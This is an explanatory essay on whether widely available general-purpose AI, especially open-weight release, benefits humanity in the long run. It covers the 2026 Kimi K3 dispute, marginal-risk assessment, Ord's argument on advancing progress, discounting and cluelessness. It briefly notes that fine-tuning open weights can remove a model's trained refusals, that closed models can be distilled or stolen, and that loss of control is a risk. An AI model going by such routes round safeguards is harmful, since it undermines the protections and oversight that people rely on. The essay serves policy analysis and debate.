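# Is widely available general-purpose AI good in the long run? Irreversible release and the arguments for and against it

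## What general-purpose AI, open release and irreversibility mean

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can perform many tasks across many fields. Earlier systems mostly did one job each, such as sorting post or playing chess, while a single general-purpose model can draft a contract, find a fault in a program and summarise a medical paper. These models have spread fast. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use a leading system every week at 700 million or more. Many use one through a company's website or app. Others download a model and run it on their own machines, and a developer cannot take back a model it has published for download. People who agree that AI is useful still disagree about whether wide availability is good in the long run, and much of their disagreement is about steps that cannot be undone.

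The benefits and harms of AI can come from the technology itself, from wide access to it, or from people having their own copies of a model. If a drug company finds a new medicine with a model that only its own staff can use, the benefit comes from the technology and does not depend on anyone else having access. A farmer who gets crop advice from a cheap chatbot benefits from wide access, which a company can provide while keeping full control of its model. A hospital that wants to run a modified model on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building, needs a copy of the model. An argument that AI will cure diseases therefore does not by itself show that anyone should publish a model for download.

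### General-purpose AI and general-purpose technology

Economists use the similar term "general-purpose technology" differently, for a technology that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It first replaced gas and oil lamps, then drove factory machines, and later made the refrigerator, the radio and the computer possible. The people who wired the first streets could not have predicted all these uses. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little at first. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades.

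"General-purpose AI" refers to the range of tasks one system can do, while "general-purpose technology", the economists' term, refers to a technology's effect on an economy over a long period. A system could do many tasks and still change the economy little if few organisations found a good use for it. AI is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology, but its adoption is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

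AI also differs from electricity in a way that matters for release. A power company can disconnect a customer, who has no way to copy the power station, whereas a trained AI model is a file that people can copy.

### Weights, open-weight models and closed models

Today's models are neural networks, layers of simple computing units joined by connections. During training, the network processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most expensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far less computing power. Someone who has the weights, a description of the network's layout and suitable hardware can run the model without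 the training data or the developer's permission.

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, another word for weights) and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An ordinary laptop could store the model but could not usefully run it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough for a personal device. So anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but not everyone can run them, although a company with the right hardware can rent out access to everybody else.

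An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually an overstatement. Most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (The framework is by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.) A licence may also attach conditions, but these are enforced through the courts and give no technical control over downloaded copies.

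A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. The developer can record the requests, refuse some of them, fix a fault for all users at once, or end access. It can also choose its users. Anthropic, an American developer, has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Governments can restrict access too, so customers who depend on a closed model risk losing it through a decision by either the developer or a government. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), US restrictions on access to the most advanced American models were already pushing businesses towards open alternatives in early July 2026.

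Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests, and the developer cannot prevent this when the weights are open. Tse and colleagues add that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken these safeguards.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, so the method works on closed models too. Because it requires a stronger teacher, distillation can help a developer catch up but cannot directly improve the best models.

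### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people and organisations. It can happen by several routes, of which publishing weights is the most visible. Cheap paid access also gives many people the capability, but the developer can still monitor use and withdraw access. This control is effective only if the developer is willing to use it and can recognise abuse.

People can also get a closed model by stealing its weights, which gives them everything they would get by downloading an open model, including the freedom to modify it. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, described closed-model companies as investing vast resources to prevent such theft. Distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's outputs, is slower and yields an imperfect copy, but it requires no break-in because a customer with enough accounts can collect the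 outputs. In 2026, a dispute arose over whether this is ordinary practice or misappropriation.

That leaves independent rediscovery, where a second team reaches a similar capability through its own work. A pure case is hard to find, because researchers read one another's papers. A.X K2, a model trained under a South Korean government project, comes fairly close. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained their own large model, planning for roughly 70 days on 512 advanced Nvidia chips, but they chose part of the design in light of results the Kimi team had published in 2025.

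A developer who decides not to publish a model's weights closes one of these routes. The effect depends on how soon the capability becomes available through the others, so one company's decision about its weights does not settle whether the world will have the capability.

### What nobody can undo

Irreversibility means that returning to the earlier state is impossible or very costly. In this debate the word covers things of very different seriousness.

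The simplest kind of irreversibility is that nobody can take back a model's weights once many people have downloaded them. Copies remain on private machines in many countries, some of them modified and renamed. The developer can delete the original and publish a safer version, but the old copies still work, and only users who choose to install the new version get the fix.

Knowledge is even harder to withdraw. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 along with a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). If every copy of the weights vanished, engineers elsewhere would still know how Moonshot had built the model. Even without the details, a demonstration that something works shows competitors where to spend their money.

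The most serious kind of irreversibility is a change in the world itself, either a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity or a lock-in, meaning a social or political arrangement that people can hardly change once it exists. Both take away a future, and nothing people learn later can make up for that loss.

A model's release can be permanent without leading to a catastrophe. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allows free copying and broad reuse, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Nobody can recall R1, but no publicly known catastrophe has followed from it. Newer models have since outperformed it, so fewer people have a reason to use it.

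R1 is weak evidence about a future model that could do much more. Even the harm from current models is uncertain, because developers of open models cannot trace how people use them, so some harm may have gone unnoticed or unattributed. People have certainly done some harm with DeepSeek's models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, relay a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Attacks like these can be serious for the victims, but societies recover from them. The case does show that an argument that a release would be disastrous has to establish what the file would let people do, as well as that nobody can take it back.

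AI could also cause irreversible social change without any model being released. For example, a government could use a secret model to entrench itself.

A developer can publish a closed model later, but it cannot close a model it has published, because the released files are permanent. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" for this reason. Nobody of note disputes this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control, and Anthropic, which did not sign it, makes the same point.

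A developer that has released model weights for years can still withhold them for a new model, as Alibaba did in late 2026 with the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series. The earlier Qwen models remained on the machines of people who had downloaded them.

An open release is harder to reverse than a closed one, but a closed release can't be fully reversed either, because customers keep the outputs they have collected and can train other models on them. Delaying an open release also means that people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime, and the delay may achieve very little if a rival publishes something similar.

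### The dispute of July 2026 and what followed

These questions became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. K3 came close to the best closed models. On AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office work, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described K3 as approaching American performance at a fraction of the cost. But according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price paid access to K3 as a discount alternative.

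Reports soon followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration also weighed sanctions against Chinese developers that it accused of distilling American models. On 24 July a group of companies published the letter defending open weights, in which they urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions. K3's weights became public only after the letter, on 26 July according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) or 27 July according to Willison and Lv.

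The number of signatories depends on when they were counted. Nvidia's copy of the letter lists 25, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, did not sign at first but joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. PPC Land reported 77 signatories in its article on Anthropic's reply. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and the August version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists about 270.

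Anthropic's absence led to accusations that it wanted a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Instead of a ban, he asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

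A day later, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace the development of automated AI research. They were concerned about the speed of AI development itself. OpenAI's chief scientist signed this appeal days after OpenAI had signed the letter for open models, which shows how different the question of speed is from the question of releasing weights.

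In the autumn the most concrete step towards restriction came from China, the source of most of the capable open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Beijing had been discussing limits on overseas access since before K3's release. On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on the weights and core technology of its most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would come under the licensing rule if it took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that foreign customers could still use the models through apps and websites.

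The draft export controls would not cover anything already public. K3's published weights would therefore be exempt, even though the model is well over the size threshold. As ChinaTalk observed, this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The consultation ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). By then, Tencent and Moonshot had begun to reduce the offensive hacking abilities of new models before releasing them.

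The United States had imposed no ban on open-weight models by late November. Officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. New restrictions that month concerned remote access to American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). On 24 November, a White House official restated the administration's strong support for open weights. The administration had told developers over the summer that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Two Republican committee chairs in the House wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese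 open-weight models. Democrats had since won majorities in both houses of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI would take.

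## How to judge a technology with many uses by its long-run total effect

In the dispute over Kimi K3, people were judging different things. The companies behind the July letter defended open-weight models as a class, some US officials were considering a ban on the Chinese ones, and the 1,324 employees were worried about how fast the whole field was moving. Judging one of these settles little about the others, so anyone who calls AI a net benefit needs to say what they are judging.

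### What a claim of net benefit has to specify

Net benefit is gains minus losses. The result depends on what we are judging, what we compare it with, how far ahead we look, and whose gains and losses we count.

We can judge a single use (a hospital's reading of X-rays), a single release (K3's weights), a policy (letting developers publish any model that passes certain tests), or the technology as a whole. The answers can differ. The hospital's use may be plainly good even though the release that made it possible is bad, because someone else can use the same weights to help build a weapon. A policy of allowing every similar release may be harmful even if a single release is harmless.

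The effect of releasing a model also depends on what would have happened without the release. If a developer publishes a model six months before a rival would have published an equally capable one, the developer is responsible for six months of earlier access and whatever good and harm occurs in that time. Most of what follows would have happened anyway. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example of farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers therefore probably made farming arrive earlier but did not determine whether it would exist. Scholars are less sure that the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not started when and where it did.

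Comparing open with closed release can also omit whole classes of risk. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop) and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does. That is reasonable when choosing between the two, but someone judging AI itself has to count these risks in full, since both kinds of model may carry them.

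Judging a technology over a longer period can reverse the verdict. An early survey of electric motors in factories would have missed most of their gains. Leaded petrol made engines run better at once, but the scale of the damage it did to children's health became clear only much later.

A total can also hide who gains and who loses. Imagine a tool that saves a million people £100 each and puts a thousand people out of jobs that paid £30,000 a year. In the first year the gains come to £100 million and the losses to £30 million, a net benefit of £70 million. The people who lost their jobs are still much worse off unless somebody compensates them. The money total also understates their loss, because £30,000 matters more to one person who loses it than £100 each matters to 300 people who gain it.

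Some people get none of a technology's benefits but can still be harmed by it. For example, AI-aided cyberattacks can hit a clinic in a region where hardly anyone uses AI. The total can also include effects on animals. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an essay in favour of faster progress, concedes in a footnote that if animals matter morally, technology may have done far more harm than good so far because of factory farming.

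Ord's method adds up value over time, and it can treat inequality as a loss in itself. He points out that it doesn't cover parts of morality that are not about value, such as personal freedoms or rules nobody may break. Adding up value therefore leaves out any right people may have to run whatever software they like, or not to be exposed to a danger they never agreed to.

### Effects that appear only when many uses combine

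When a technology has many uses that don't affect one another, we can judge it by judging each use and adding up the results.

Suppose a thousand banks each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On a typical day, about ten banks have trouble. If all thousand banks instead use the same model, with the same 1% chance of failure, then on most days nothing happens, but several times a year every bank fails at once and the country loses its banking system. Both cases average ten failures a day, and each bank has the same 1% risk, so inspecting a single bank would not reveal the difference.

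Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this problem monoculture. They cite as a precedent Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploited flaws in widely used processors and so put a very large number of computers at risk at once. They expect open-weight models to make monoculture less severe, because users can adapt them in different directions. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, warn that if a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a flaw in one model spreads to every application built on it, and the original developer cannot push out a repair. Which effect is stronger depends on whether users' changes happen to remove the flaw. Fine-tuning a model on hospital records, for example, will not usually repair a weakness it already had.

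One system's failure can also disrupt another even when the two share no flaw. Bengio and colleagues recall that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Inspecting only the airports would have missed this problem.

Judging each use separately can miss benefits for the same reason. A home refrigerator is more useful once shops and lorries have refrigeration too. An AI model that designs medicines is of little use if trials remain the bottleneck, so its value grows if another model speeds them up.

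### Marginal risk

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, let alone every combination of uses, so practical assessments usually narrow the question to marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues worked out this approach for open-weight models in 2024. They define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search.

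*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. To assess the worry that criminals will use an open model to write scam emails, an assessor first states exactly who would do what to whom. The next two steps are to establish how much of this crime exists without open models, and how well spam filters, banks and the police already deal with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the open model adds to the risk, for example that its emails fool more people than emails written by hand or with a closed model. The fifth step is to assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

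Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier work on seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. They found that, as of early 2024, most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing technology already poses. Some studies showed that a model could produce dangerous information but did not test whether a search engine would produce it too. This lack of evidence does not show that the marginal risk is low, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the answers to change as models and defences improved.

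The idea caught on quickly. By January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. But in late 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

The increase should be given as an absolute number because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Some dangers also have no baseline from which to measure an increase. One can estimate how often cyberattacks happen without AI, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no such baseline for an AI system escaping human control.

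Net benefit depends on marginal gains as well as marginal risk. If a farmer can already get good crop advice from a cheap closed chatbot, the gain from an open release is only what it adds, such as a version that works offline or in a language no company serves.

### How small additions compound

The main objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that small additions can build up. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can substantially increase total risk even if the risk added by each one looks acceptable.

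Suppose each release has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and so a 99.5% chance of passing safely. The chance that twenty releases all pass safely is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of a catastrophe. After a hundred releases, that chance rises to about 39%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 0.5%.

The calculation holds only if each model adds a new 0.5%. If the twentieth model lets the same people do the same things as the nineteenth, it adds almost nothing to the total. So the objection is strongest when capabilities keep rising, and weak when developers publish another model similar to existing ones.

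Comparing each new model only with earlier ones can hide how much risk has built up in total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines, a world without modern AI and the most dangerous models already available. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster was 0.1% before AI, and each of ten models raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The tenth model adds only 0.1 points compared with the ninth, but together the ten have raised the yearly chance from 0.1% to 1.1%. Developers are inconsistent about which comparison they report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens the result to the frog in slowly heating water, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for a developer to measure each open release against its own previous one.

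Companies have a motive to choose the comparison that suits them. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, some safety policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If every company reasons this way, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to, a danger that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises. Tse and colleagues' advice has a milder version of this problem. They want the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below. As closed models improve, an open model of any given strength moves into the lighter category, even though its abilities haven't changed.

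It would still be a mistake to drop marginal risk, as a dispute on the forum LessWrong shows. The post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept as an excuse for taking unacceptable risks. Someone replied that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk can't be much smaller than the total. But this depends on how the risks overlap. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2%. If one of them quit, it would still be 96%. That developer's marginal risk is therefore about three percentage points, even though a catastrophe is almost certain either way.

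Both numbers are right, and they suit different decisions. A single company deciding whether to publish needs to know what its own release would change. A government, or a group of companies that can act together, has some control over the whole series of releases and needs to know the total danger. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review from time to time whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Such a review has to look ahead when weights are open, because a developer who finds at the fifteenth release that the total is too high cannot take back the first fourteen.

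### Ord's argument about advancing progress

Many people defend AI without referring to any particular release. They argue that AI speeds up science and economic growth, and that life has become longer, freer and richer as these advanced, so it is better to reach the next stage sooner. Ord identified a gap in this argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research group Forethought.

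He asks us to imagine that every kind of progress, including moral and political progress, happens a year earlier than it otherwise would. Whether this is good depends on how humanity's history ends.

A history of ten periods worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 has a total value of 55. If progress jumps ahead by one period, people skip the first and start with the one worth 2. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example because an asteroid hits the Earth, there is time for an eleventh period worth 11, and the total rises to 65. But if humanity ends because somebody invents a certain weapon, and progress also brings that invention forward by one period, there is no eleventh period and the total falls to 54. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album where each song is better than the last. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear one song fewer.

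*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives the general result for a one-time jump ahead in progress. If humanity's end date is fixed, the gain is roughly the value of a year at the end minus the value of a year now, multiplied by the number of years skipped. If the end comes earlier by the same amount, the jump loses the value of the years skipped. Neither result depends on how long humanity lasts. A permanent speed-up, by contrast, shortens every later stage if the end moves with progress, so a 1% speed-up would lose about 1% of the value of the whole future.

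One reply is that the possible gain in the example is much bigger than the possible loss. Advancing by a period gains 10 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it is not, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a fixed date is above 1 in 11. More generally, that chance has to exceed the value of a period now divided by the value of the extra period at the end. Someone who expects the last years to be ten times as good as the present ones should therefore favour faster progress if the chance is above 10%. If life instead levels off near today's standard, a fixed date has to be close to certain for faster progress to be worthwhile.

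*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* develops a reply of this kind. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably confined to one planet, badly governed and short-lived. The histories that end from outside causes therefore contain most of the value, and we should act as if we live in one of them. The essay acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument. If self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely and the other histories only 10 times as valuable, the conclusion reverses. Faster progress may also make a self-inflicted ending more likely. A further problem is that Ord's formula does not include the total value of a history. A long and widely spread civilisation gives us a reason to advance progress only if its final years are better than ours, so the essay's points about length support its conclusion less than they seem to.

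Others reply that faster progress can reduce total risk by shortening a dangerous period. If humanity faces a 1% chance of destruction in each year that it lacks some protection, the total risk is about 9.6% over ten such years and about 4.9% over five. Ord accepts that advancing progress can be good if it avoids some risk in this way, even if it also brings later dangers sooner. Economists have built models that weigh these two effects. Ord doubts the version of the argument that relies on natural hazards, because the natural risk of extinction is small and progress seems to have introduced larger risks.

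Ord compares earlier progress with later progress, so his argument does not challenge the view that progress is better than stagnation. He does not argue that advancing progress is bad, or estimate which kind of ending is more likely. His model also assumes that everything advances together, which hardly ever happens in practice. A new AI model may improve programming within weeks while courts and parliaments carry on as before. Ord is open to speeding up some kinds of progress ahead of others, which he calls differential progress. This is awkward for people who favor progress in general, because if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts would be worse than advancing everything.

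Under this argument, we cannot conclude that faster AI is good because progress has been good without also judging whether AI would bring a final catastrophe closer. The argument does not show that faster development or any particular release is bad. The same reasoning applies to permanent lock-in under a bad regime, which would also prevent the better periods that might have followed.

### Whether past technologies are a guide

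Much of the optimism about AI rests on an inference from past technologies, so that inference is worth examining. People feared the railway, electricity and the computer, but each turned out well on the whole, and optimists see no reason for AI to be different.

This is evidence about ordinary harms. Societies have repeatedly found ways to live with dangerous inventions, and forecasts of ruin have often been wrong. But part of the reason is that people added brakes, fuses, licences and safety laws, many of them after serious accidents. The record supports the claim that technology has done well with such corrections, but it gives less support to releasing a technology in a form that nobody can correct afterwards.

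The record is worse evidence about extinction, since only survivors can look back. If a hundred worlds each developed twenty technologies, and each technology had a 5% chance of killing everyone, about 36 worlds would survive. Historians in those worlds would see twenty feared technologies and no extinction, and some would conclude that such fears are always exaggerated. Historians in worlds where all twenty technologies were perfectly safe would have the same record.

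Survival may still be evidence of safety, though philosophers disagree about how to treat it. In this example, a safe world is certain to survive and a dangerous one survives 36% of the time, so someone who started with even odds and counted survival as ordinary evidence would end up about 74% confident of living in a safe world. Others object that we could not have observed the opposite, so survival should change our confidence little or not at all. This problem is limited to disasters that leave nobody to record them. Lesser catastrophes and near misses leave witnesses, so their frequency is better evidence of how dangerous the world is than our survival.

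The record is also short for technologies that could kill everyone. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, by Ord's figure, but for nearly all of that time they had no technology that could plausibly have done so. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. Ord's objection applies here as well. Progress could be bringing humanity's end closer even though historians can show that it has raised the quality of life on average. Early research may give little warning of such dangers. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* notes that the first nuclear physicists could have guessed that their work would lead to large explosives, but learned only later that it would lead to weapons able to destroy whole cities.

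### Discounting the future

Ord's sums give a year in the distant future the same weight as a year now. Economists usually give it less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm a century away counts for about 5% of the same harm today (1/1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 1%, it counts for about 37%. At 3% over five centuries, it counts for less than a two-millionth. If we discounted deaths this way, eight billion deaths in 2526 would count for about as much as 3,000 today.

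The choice of discount rate can decide whether advancing progress looks good. In the ten-period example, the shorter history lost by 54 to 55. At a discount rate of 3% per period, it wins by about 46.5 to 46.2, because the better periods come sooner and the loss at the end is far enough away to count for less. The Forethought essay accepts that impatience can justify advancing progress in this way, and describes the result as robbing tomorrow to pay for today.

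Discounting future money makes sense because £100 today can earn interest, and because people in a century will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. Neither reason applies to pain or happiness as such. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) think it clear that we should save two people from torture in a hundred years' time rather than one person in ten years' time. Ord adds that in experiments people are roughly indifferent to when others, such as future generations, receive benefits, whatever timing they prefer for themselves.

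A better reason to discount future benefits is that the people who would receive them may never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, a benefit a century away has only about a 90% chance of reaching anyone. That justifies a much lower discount rate than 3%. Ord would rather include this risk in the probabilities of different outcomes than fix it as a rate, because our choices can change it. A fixed rate can't help us judge whether an AI release makes extinction more likely, because it assumes the release has no effect on that risk.

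Some economists defend discounting by arguing that without it, an endless future adds up to infinity, and infinite totals can't be compared. Ord avoids this problem by considering only futures of finite length, however long. He admits that without heavy discounting, guesses about the distant future can dominate the calculation, whereas at a 3% rate they would have little effect on the result.

### Whether anyone can foresee the long run

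Those guesses lead to the most sweeping objection to long-run assessment, which philosophers call cluelessness and which James Lenman pressed in 2000. Almost anything we do affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. Someone who saves a stranger's life cannot know whether the stranger's descendants ten generations later will include a great doctor or a tyrant. Since we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's total effects, it is unclear how the total can guide us.

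Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that in simple cases the unknown effects give us no reason to prefer either option. The stranger we save might have a tyrant among their descendants, but a tyrant is just as likely to descend from someone else if the stranger dies. These possibilities cancel out, so the visible good of saving a life decides the matter. She thought the objection much harder to answer when we have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Wide access to AI looks like one of these harder cases, because it may spread the means of attack but may also strengthen defence and prevent a dangerous concentration of power. There are specific arguments for each of these effects, and we can't assume they are equally strong.

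We can't trace the effects of most actions over a thousand years, but Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley offer a partial solution. They picture a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. Nobody can predict where the ball will be in an hour while it is rolling, but if it drops into the hole, it will stay there. Human extinction is like the hole, and the values built into very capable AI systems that last indefinitely might be too. If an action changes the chance of falling into such a state, we can say something about its effect on the far future.

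Greaves and colleagues use the example of a system for deflecting asteroids. They take an estimate that it would cost $20 billion and halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected future people, that reduction would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. This result depends on one's moral view. People who care about making lives good, but see no value in creating more good lives, would not count it as a loss if most of those 100 trillion people never existed. Greaves and colleagues answer that even people with this view should care about other lasting states, such as whether powerful AI systems have good values.

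The asteroid example is also easier to judge than AI policy usually is, because everybody can tell that a system that deflects asteroids lowers the chance of an impact. Publishing the weights of a capable model could raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe, depending on who uses it and what others would have released. Two people who agree that extinction is the outcome to avoid can therefore still disagree about the release. Greaves and colleagues suggest that when we know too little to act well, the best step may be to fund research into long-run effects, or to save the money until a better opportunity comes.

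## The case for making capable AI widely available

Some people argue that because nobody knows which uses of AI will matter most, as many people as possible should be free to look for them, and societies should deal with the harms as they appear. Most supporters of this view want open weights as well as cheap access, though cheap access alone would provide much of the benefit they promise.

### What the supporters argue

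Microsoft and the 24 other organisations that first signed the July 2026 letter compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that America will lead in AI only if the technology reaches "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". With open weights, a small firm or a university can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. Several companies can offer the same model, so they have to compete on price. Customers who hold their own copy can't be locked into one supplier, and they keep whatever they build on it.

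The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if a country relies on only a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its flaws and repair them. The signatories therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits harms that a society can survive and learn from, but in a catastrophe the protections would come too late.

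Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the letter his first post on Twitter, according to the analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Yann LeCun, long a leader of AI research at Meta, had made the case more strongly a few years earlier, calling the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He thought proprietary systems would soon control much of what people read and watch, and that their near-term dangers were considerably greater than "any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open ones.

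Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a more modest case, that open and closed models complement each other. Closed developers have a strong incentive to maintain polished products, while people who want to adapt a model or run it themselves need the weights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models also protect liberty by making it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Someone who sees this access as a right could favour open weights even if the overall harms slightly outweighed the benefits.

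*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It argues that anyone who wants a restriction should have evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence, as we would expect for a restriction on speech or electricity. It accepts that governments could, if necessary, require independent tests before release and a documented decision that weighs the foreseeable risks.

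Under such a rule, whether to restrict a model depends largely on the evidence at the time. According to the essay, even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages as of August 2025. Anthropic later kept its Mythos model from general release because, as RedMonk recounts, it feared the model would make software flaws trivial to find and exploit. A supporter of the rule could accept restricting such a model while keeping the general presumption in favour of openness.

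### Why users matter so much

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the economic theory behind these arguments in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* They noticed that the maker of a general-purpose technology sells an unfinished product. The transistor, for example, did nothing useful by itself. Makers of hearing aids, radios and computers each had to work out how to use it, and most of its value came from their inventions.

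Suppose a software firm could build a tool worth £100,000 to clinics. Development would cost £80,000 and the computing power to run the AI model another £5,000, so the tool would leave society £15,000 better off. If the firm can use the model for £5,000, it builds the tool. If the model's owner charges £30,000, the firm would lose £10,000, so it drops the idea. The clinics go without the tool, and the owner earns nothing from it. The owner may still prefer the high price because other customers will pay it.

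A company deciding who can use its model will also tend to give too little weight to the inventions lost when it refuses people access, because most of their value would have gone to others. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had captured about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948.

When a software firm decides not to build a useful AI tool for clinics, other fields lose too. A successful tool would increase demand for AI, which makes it worthwhile to improve the models, and better models help inventors in fields such as farming or law. The firm isn't paid for that benefit, so it ignores it when deciding whether to build the tool. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both the makers and the users of a general-purpose technology tend to innovate too little and too late.

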